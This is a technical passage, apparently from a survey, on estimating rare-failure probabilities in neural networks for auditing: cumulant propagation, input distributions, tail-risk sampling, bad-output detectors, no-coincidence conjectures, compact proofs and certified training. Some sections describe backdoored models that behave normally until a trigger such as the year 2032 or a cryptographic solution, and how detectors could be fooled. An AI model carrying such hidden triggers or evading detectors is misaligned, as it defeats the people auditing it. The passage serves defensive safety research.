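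2. Apply the first layer's weights. The means and covariances of the weighted sums follow exactly from those of the inputs.
3. Pass the sums through the ReLU units. Treat each sum z as normal, and calculate the mean and variance of max(0, z) from a formula. Multiply the covariance of each pair of units by the chance that the first is on and by the chance that the second is on.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, apply the final weights, and read off the mean of the output.

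For example, if z has mean 0 and variance 1, the unit's output has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. If two such sums have a covariance of 0.2, step 3 gives their outputs a covariance of 0.2 × ½ × ½ = 0.05. The exact value is 0.053.

The rule in step 3 is accurate only when covariances are small. In a random network of width n, two different units in a layer typically have a covariance of around 1/√n, or 0.06 at width 256, and the rule's error is even smaller. But in the two-unit network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the sums x and −x have a covariance of −1, and the rule gives the output a variance of 0.18, half the true value of 0.36. Trained networks probably contain many units that depend on each other this strongly.

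More accurate versions track cumulants up to some higher order K. Wu and colleagues prove that, for units that compute polynomials and a fixed number of layers, the mean squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/n<sup>K</sup>. When the target error is small enough, their best version needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach it. In their experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions had an error around 1,000 times smaller than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four, for the same amount of computation. With eight layers, versions with K of 4 or more did worse than sampling.

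The errors build up from layer to layer, whereas depth does not make sampling less accurate. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most proportional to (L/n)<sup>K</sup> for L hidden layers, so a deeper network would have to be wider to keep the same bound. Their comparison also counts arithmetic operations. Their current program is less competitive in running time, though it still beats sampling with two hidden layers.

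To test low probabilities, they replaced the last layer of ReLU units with units that output 1 if z exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then a weighted sum of small probabilities. Third-order cumulants greatly affect the estimates of these probabilities. A normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135. If the distribution is slightly lopsided, with a third cumulant of 0.1, the corrected estimate is 0.00194, which is 44 percent higher.

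At width 256 with four hidden layers, cumulant propagation with K = 3 used as much compute as drawing 5,695 samples. Sampling with that much compute fails for probabilities below about 1 in 5,695, where its squared error is larger than that of always answering zero. Cumulant propagation kept its relative error under 30 percent down to probabilities 100 times lower, or about 2 in a million. It had lower error than the alternatives, including always answering zero, until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower. At still smaller probabilities, no method did much better than always answering zero. These errors are averages over many random networks, so the estimate can still be badly wrong on particular networks. If P and NP differ, the hardness of relative estimates implies that such networks exist.

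Wu and colleagues also trained a network by lowering a mechanistic estimate, without using any sample inputs. The network, a student of width 8, learned to imitate a random teacher of width 16, though slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. They suggest that the estimate may have become less reliable as training moved the student's weights away from random values.

The method has no good guarantee for trained networks, and a simple example shows how badly any layer-by-layer summary can fail. Let h be a complicated function that gives 1 on half of all inputs. The first layer computes h(x) and passes on both x and h(x). The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results agree. They always agree, so the true probability of outputting 1 is 1. A summary that can't express how h depends on x treats the two results as independent and gives ½. The Alignment Research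 Center considers the layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed for this reason and wants methods that describe all the layers together. Wu and colleagues expect that estimates for trained networks will need a record of how training selected the weights.

### The choice of distribution

Even a perfect estimate of p applies only to inputs drawn from D, and the inputs the network receives after release may come from another distribution, D′. If D′ makes no input more than k times as likely as D does, the chance of the behavior under D′ is at most k × p. For example, if p is 10<sup>−12</sup> and k is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a billion per use.

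The guarantee fails against an adversary. Suppose exactly one 60-bit string triggers the behavior and D is uniform, so p = 2<sup>−60</sup>. Someone who knows the string can send it every time, which makes k = 2<sup>60</sup> and k × p = 1. To rule this out with an estimate under D, the auditor would have to show that p is below 2<sup>−60</sup>. Since that is the smallest positive value p can take, she would have to show that p is zero, which means deciding whether any input triggers the behavior.

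The Alignment Research Center wants D to be broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to any input the model might receive. One way is to add noise to the training data, but most of the resulting inputs would be unrealistic. Another is to define D by the methods that a team searching for bad inputs uses to turn random choices into test inputs, perhaps including other AI systems that rewrite prompts. An estimate could show that these methods have a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing a bad input, even if the team never finds one.

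Neither method covers a model whose trigger the testers can't imitate. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) describes a model that might behave normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers can write false news reports from 2032, which would sometimes trigger a model that checks the date carelessly. A more careful model might respond only to the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that is expected to be solved by then. If the testers can't produce the solution, D gives that input a negligible probability, and the estimate stays low.

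In reply, the Alignment Research Center hopes to build whatever information the model has about its future inputs into D. If the model can recognize that it is really 2032, the estimate should use the same information. This is the most ambitious and most doubtful part of the program, since it requires extracting that information from the model, a separate problem that the center has worked on but not fully solved. The theorems on cumulant propagation assume normally distributed inputs, and Wu and colleagues list distributions known only through examples, such as real prompts, as an open challenge.

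The choice of D is less of a problem when the randomness comes from the model. A chatbot usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computes, so the same prompt can produce a harmless reply a million times and then a harmful one. Almost every text has positive probability, so it is pointless to ask whether a harmful reply is possible. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, therefore estimates how probable a harmful reply is, since rare replies will occur when people query models billions of times a day.

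Angell and colleagues alter the model's activations to make an unsafe version that gives harmful replies much more often, then use importance sampling to correct for the change. If the unsafe version writes a certain harmful reply with probability 10<sup>−3</sup> and the original with probability 10<sup>−9</sup>, each sample of that reply counts as one millionth of a harmful reply. Both probabilities can be computed directly from the models, and the method needs far fewer samples than the original model would. But it estimates the probability for only one prompt at a time, so an auditor who doesn't know the triggering prompt would still have to find it.

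### The detector of bad outputs

All these estimates need a program that decides which outputs are bad, like the judge in Feng and Stiller's theorems. This is trivial when the output is a single token. For a proposed engineering project that might conceal a weapon, the Alignment Research Center would use a weaker, trusted AI system to decide. That system could take more time than the model it checks, query the model about each part of the plan, and flag anything it doesn't understand.

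The detector can miss most harmful outputs and still be useful. If it flags one harmful plan in 1,000, the estimate is 1,000 times too low, but a model that sometimes produces harmful plans may still get a higher estimate than one that never does. The estimate fails if the model can identify a kind of harm that the detector never flags and produces only that kind.

False alarms cause the opposite problem. Small changes to an image can fool a classifier, and some harmless plans might similarly fool the detector. If a harmless model produces such a plan once in a billion uses, and a deceptive model produces a harmful plan once in a trillion, the estimates for the two models will be almost equal. The Alignment Research Center does not yet know how to build a detector that avoids both problems. It has given the detector lower priority because it thinks the estimation methods are more likely to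 fail.

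## Whether the training process or an explanation of the network can help

The hardness theorems apply to an auditor who receives only a network's weights. The developer also has the training data, the random seed, every intermediate version of the weights and perhaps a theory of how the finished network works. Some of this could make the auditor's job easier. Complexity theorists call such help *advice*, an extra string that a program receives along with its input.

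### A hint that settles a hard case

Suppose a network has a number N built into its weights. It reads a whole number y in binary and outputs 1 exactly when y divides N and lies between 2 and 80. For N = 8,051, the hint "83 × 97, both prime" shows that no input triggers an output of 1, because the only divisors of N are 1, 83, 97 and 8,051. The auditor also needs a guide to the weights to confirm that they carry out this test.

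Nobody needs the hint for such a small number. But if N has 600 digits and the upper limit on y is similarly large, ordinary computers have no known efficient method for finding the factors. Checking them takes one multiplication and two quick primality tests. A developer who made N by multiplying two primes can supply the hint without further computation.

A hint that a fast program can check is a short proof of safety, so unless NP equals coNP, some safe networks have no such hint. A record of the training run doesn't change this in the worst case. If the "training procedure" just writes down the network for a given 3SAT formula, the record contains only the formula, which the auditor could already read from the weights.

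The training record can therefore help only if the way real training builds networks makes them easier to explain, or if the auditor accepts something weaker than a proof. The Alignment Research Center's approach depends on both.

### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes the *matching sampling principle*, which holds that every network has a short explanation that would let a mechanistic estimator predict the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. The explanation could be as long as the list of weights, and people need not be able to understand it, provided a program can use it.

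In symbols, let θ be the weights and M<sub>θ</sub> the network, including any detector of bad outputs. Split each input into two random strings of bits, c and x. The principle states that every architecture M has an estimator G such that, for all weights θ, there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, for which the following holds at every error level ε > 0:

1. G(θ, π, c, ε) takes at most about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network.
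2. E<sub>c</sub>[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E<sub>x</sub>[M<sub>θ</sub>(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E<sub>c</sub>[Var<sub>x</sub> M<sub>θ</sub>(c, x)].
3. G is mechanistic.

Here E<sub>c</sub> and E<sub>x</sub> are averages over c and x, and Var<sub>x</sub> is the variance over x. The right-hand side is the average squared error of sampling with 1/ε² runs. The string c is included because π could simply contain the answer if the estimator had to answer only one question about the network. The estimator instead has to answer a different question for each value of c, and a short π can't contain all the answers.

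Suppose a circuit reads 100 bits and outputs 1 on 49 percent of inputs, although a rough calculation from its structure predicts 50 percent. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If the circuit depends only on its first 10 bits, π can include this fact, and the estimator can find the exact average by trying all 1,024 settings of those bits.

The third condition has no formal definition, but without it the principle would be trivial, because sampling already meets the other two. The Alignment Research Center illustrates the idea with a network on n-bit inputs whose average output is 0 according to a rough calculation. The estimator then tries 100 inputs, and the network outputs 1 on all of them. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1 for the average. A mechanistic estimator should answer 100/2<sup>n</sup>, because it has found no structural reason for the other inputs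 to behave like those 100.

NP-hardness doesn't contradict the principle, because the principle only requires an estimator to be as accurate as sampling. This also makes the principle weak for rare behaviors. Suppose the network outputs 1 with probability p for every c, and 0 otherwise. An estimate of zero has a squared error of p², and the principle allows ε²p(1 − p), so an estimate of zero is accurate enough when p is below about ε². With a budget of a million runs, an estimator could report zero for any behavior rarer than one in a million and still satisfy the inequality. The principle doesn't imply that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do far better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones, but the center hopes it will.

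### Building the explanation during training

An explanation helps only if it can be found, so the *train and explain* form of the principle also requires a way to find it. For every training algorithm T that turns a random seed s into weights T(s), there should be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into an explanation E(s) and takes at most a constant factor longer than T. The time limit and the mechanistic condition stay the same, and the error bound becomes an average over s as well as c.

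If T is gradient descent, E might follow the run and extend the explanation each time training changes the weights. If explaining took exactly as long as training, the developer would need twice as much computation, which the center considers a small burden for avoiding a catastrophe. Because the bound is an average over seeds, the estimate could still be badly wrong for a few training runs.

The explanation also isn't a certificate that the estimator can check. Suppose a training algorithm tries many random settings of the weights and keeps the one with the most unusual average output. The explaining algorithm can follow this process and record that the average is unusual, but it may have no short proof. The estimator has to take the record as correct, so an auditor who doesn't trust the developer has to rerun the explaining algorithm herself or find another way to confirm that the developer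 ran it honestly. The Alignment Research Center also considers requiring explanations that the estimator can check. It would then multiply the time allowed for the estimator by the length of θ, which it doubts would be practical. For a model with 671 billion weights, the factor would be at least 671 billion.

Researchers have proven only special cases of the principle. One is Wu and colleagues' theorem on cumulant propagation in wide random networks. These networks need no explanation because random weights have no structure to explain. The Alignment Research Center also reports methods that match sampling for some other random problems, such as estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a random formula.

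The center has made partial progress on trained networks with a single very wide hidden layer, in which gradient descent adjusts only the output weights. The explanation of such a network consists of coefficients that describe it as a polynomial in its inputs, and the center believes a program could learn them alongside training. The estimate is an infinite sum of terms built from these coefficients. In 2025 the center could approximate the sum by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, and was still looking for an efficient method for less extreme cases. The train and explain form is a conjecture for networks in which training adjusts every layer.

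### Explanations for unlikely properties

The belief that such explanations exist comes from a more general principle, proposed by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, if 11 percent of the digits of pi were 3s, instead of the expected 10 percent, mathematicians would look for an explanation and expect to find one.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states this as a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which are networks of logic gates that map different inputs to different outputs. Let C be such a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. Here the allowed inputs are those ending in n zeros, and the bad outputs are too, so P(C) means that no allowed input triggers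 a bad output.

There are 2<sup>2n</sup> allowed inputs. If the outputs were random, each would be bad with probability 2<sup>−n</sup>, so the chance that none is bad would be about

(1 − 2<sup>−n</sup>)<sup>2<sup>2n</sup></sup> ≈ e<sup>−2<sup>n</sup></sup>.

For n = 10 this is about 10<sup>−445</sup>. Some circuits do have the property for an obvious reason. A circuit that flips every bit, for instance, turns n zeros at the end into n ones. The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is that every circuit with the property has a reason that a program can check. More exactly, there is a polynomial-time program V that reads a circuit and an advice string π, such that:

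- for every C with property P, some π of polynomial length makes V accept;
- for 99 percent of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

If the second condition applied to every circuit without P, an accepted π would be a proof that the circuit has P, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Checking P is coNP-hard because any ordinary circuit D with n inputs and one output can be turned into a reversible circuit that maps (x, y, z) to itself if D(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. When z is all zeros, the output ends in zeros exactly when D(x) = 1, so the new circuit has P exactly when D never outputs 1.

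The allowance for 1 percent of random circuits makes the task much easier. Hilton points out that V only has to detect structure that sets a circuit apart from random ones and could be responsible for the property. For example, V might count the gates of each type and accept any circuit with unusual proportions as "possibly structured".

V would therefore accept some circuits that have triggering inputs. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only the scrambled part matters, and it has 2<sup>n</sup> allowed inputs, each of which is a triggering input with probability 2<sup>−n</sup>. The chance that none is triggering is about 1/e, or 37 percent. The Alignment Research Center expects V to accept all circuits of this kind, since it has to accept the 37 percent that have no triggering input. About 63 percent would have one, so an auditor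 couldn't conclude from V's acceptance that a circuit has none.

The conjecture is unproven. The center suspects that if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle it, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption, a slightly weakened version implies arbitrarily stronger ones.

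In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose a version of the conjecture for neural networks. They first needed random networks that behave like random functions, so that a property could count as a coincidence. Using an approximation for wide networks, they show that a deep random network gives nearly independent outputs on different inputs exactly when its units are nonlinear and their average output is zero for a standard normal input. Tanh units meet this condition, but ReLU units meet it only if one subtracts their average, 0.399, from each output.

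Dunbar and Aaronson's conjecture concerns tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs, n units per layer, random normal weights and a depth proportional to log n. P is now the property that no input of +1s and −1s makes all n outputs negative. V must meet the same conditions as before, including the 99 percent condition. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true. If it is false, they would expect inscrutable circuits to be common and to occur inside AI models.

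The conjecture probably needs a property other than P. If the outputs behave as if they were independent, each of the 2<sup>n</sup> inputs gives n negative outputs with probability 2<sup>−n</sup>, so about 37 percent of random networks would have P. V would have to accept all of them, but the conjecture allows it to accept only 1 percent of random networks. Requiring only the first n/2 outputs to be negative would fix this. A typical network would have about 2<sup>n/2</sup> triggering inputs, so having none would be a coincidence.

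### Proofs from interpretability

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a trained network this way can shorten a proof about it. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one attention head and about 8,300 weights, and on average the models were right on 99.92 percent of sequences.

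Attention lets a transformer take more information from some positions in its input than from others. These models give a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then output the number that receives the most. Gross and colleagues used this explanation to write programs that compute a guaranteed lower bound on a model's accuracy. They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations its program performs.

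| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proven |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 2<sup>47</sup> (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2<sup>25</sup> (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Bound parts of the model separately | 2<sup>21</sup> (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating out averages | 2<sup>21</sup> (2 million) | 34.9% |

The second proof avoids running the model on most of the 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 17 million, possible sequences. Gross and colleagues show that a model is right on a sequence if it is right on every simpler sequence that contains only the largest number, the last number and at most one other number from the original. This cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the bound by less than five percentage points.

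The shorter proofs assume the worst case for each part of the model separately, even when no single input could produce all the worst cases together. When one part varies a lot with the last number and another varies only a little, treating the average effect separately from the remaining variation raises the bound from 34.9 to 70.2 percent with about the same amount of computation.

Gross and colleagues see small unexplained errors as the main obstacle. A model's attention depends on a product of several matrices. Replacing each matrix with a simple approximation changes the product very little in practice, because the errors don't reinforce each other. But a proof has to allow for the possibility that they do, which makes its error bound orders of magnitude too large. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the errors stay small, and suggest replacing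 worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates that assume typical errors.

These proofs bound average accuracy, which doesn't rule out a triggering input. A bound of 95.31 percent leaves room for errors on about 790,000 sequences. To rule out even one error, the bound would have to exceed 99.99999 percent, which is impossible for a model that makes any mistakes. The models are also tiny. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading explanations, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound or a shorter proof, and cites two later papers on the method. Such grading can be useful even if the proof is too weak to certify the model.

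### The difficulty of finding an explanation

Gross and colleagues worked out the algorithm largely by hand. For larger models, researchers want programs that find *circuits*, which in interpretability are small sets of units that reproduce some behavior without the rest of the network. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) classifies the difficulty of many such searches. The table gives some of its results for circuits that must work on one given input and for circuits that must work on every input.

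| Task | One input | Every input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit of limited size that reproduces the output | NP-complete | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete |
| Find a limited number of units whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Decide whether removing up to k units from a given set always leaves the output unchanged | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Find a circuit of any size and one unit in it that the circuit needs | Polynomial | Open |
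| Find units that respond to one list of inputs but not to another | Polynomial | Open |

The smallest circuit that reproduces the output is also hard to approximate. Under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, Adolfi and colleagues rule out efficient methods that come within a fixed number of units of the smallest size or within any chosen percentage of it, as well as several kinds that may use random choices or make occasional mistakes. Limiting the number of layers doesn't make the problem easy either.

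Finding a circuit with one necessary unit is easy with binary search. Suppose the units are removed one at a time, in any order. The whole network gives the right output, so if the output is wrong once every unit is gone, some removal must turn a right output into a wrong one. The unit removed at that step is necessary to the circuit that existed just before it. A program can find such a step in a network of a million units with about 20 tests, but the circuit may still contain many units that it doesn't need.

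Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks might have structure that makes the hard searches easy. They think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing methods often disagree with each other or find circuits that fail on new inputs, but these problems are weak evidence that the searches are hard.

Searching for a circuit that works on every input is especially hard because even checking a proposed one is a trigger question. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) feed the same input to the full network and a copy of the circuit, then use a verifier to check whether any input in a given region makes their outputs differ by more than a tolerance δ. On standard image models, the verifier α,β-CROWN could certify circuits over whole regions of inputs, while tiny changes to an image could break circuits found by sampling.

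Their simplest search goes through the units once, using one verifier call per unit, and removes each one that the verifier can show to be unnecessary. A more thorough search repeats this until no single unit can be removed. Even then, the circuit may be larger than necessary. In one of their examples, three units compute x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is x₂. Removing any one unit breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves it correct.

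A certified circuit, whose output is always within δ of the network's, could help the auditor. If the circuit's output never reaches t − δ, the network's never reaches t, so she only has to bound the output of the smaller circuit. But proving that the two always agree this closely can be as hard as answering the original question. If the circuit is empty and always outputs 0, for example, she has to check whether the network's output ever exceeds δ in absolute value. Interpretability therefore has the same worst-case hardness whenever it must provide a guarantee for every input. It can still help with a particular network, as it did with the models that find the largest number.

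### Training networks to be easy to verify

A developer can also avoid hard networks by training one that a particular verifier can handle. In *certified training*, each training step computes an upper bound on the bad output, for example with interval arithmetic, and adjusts the weights to lower this bound along with the usual error. If the final bound is below the threshold, the verifier's calculation is a short proof of safety. NP-hardness doesn't prevent this, because the developer only needs one network that works well and has such a proof.

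Some of the improvement doesn't require changing the function the network computes. For example, the networks ReLU(x) and 5 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x) compute the same function for x between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1 for the first and 5 for the second, so certified training would favor the first.

Other functions, such as the larger of two numbers under the triangle relaxation, have no version with exact bounds, so a developer who needs exact bounds has to use a different function. Training also tends to lower the bounds by making the network less sensitive to its inputs, which makes it worse at telling similar inputs apart.

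The loss of accuracy is large even for small image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, ordinarily trained networks classify about 95 percent of test images correctly. The best certified methods published up to 2024 produced networks that classified a little over half correctly when trained to tolerate changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range in every pixel. Verifiers could prove the answer correct and stable for about 35 to 40 percent of test images. For changes of up to 2/255, the figures were roughly 80 and 63 percent. Each guarantee covers only changes within the allowed range to one particular test image.
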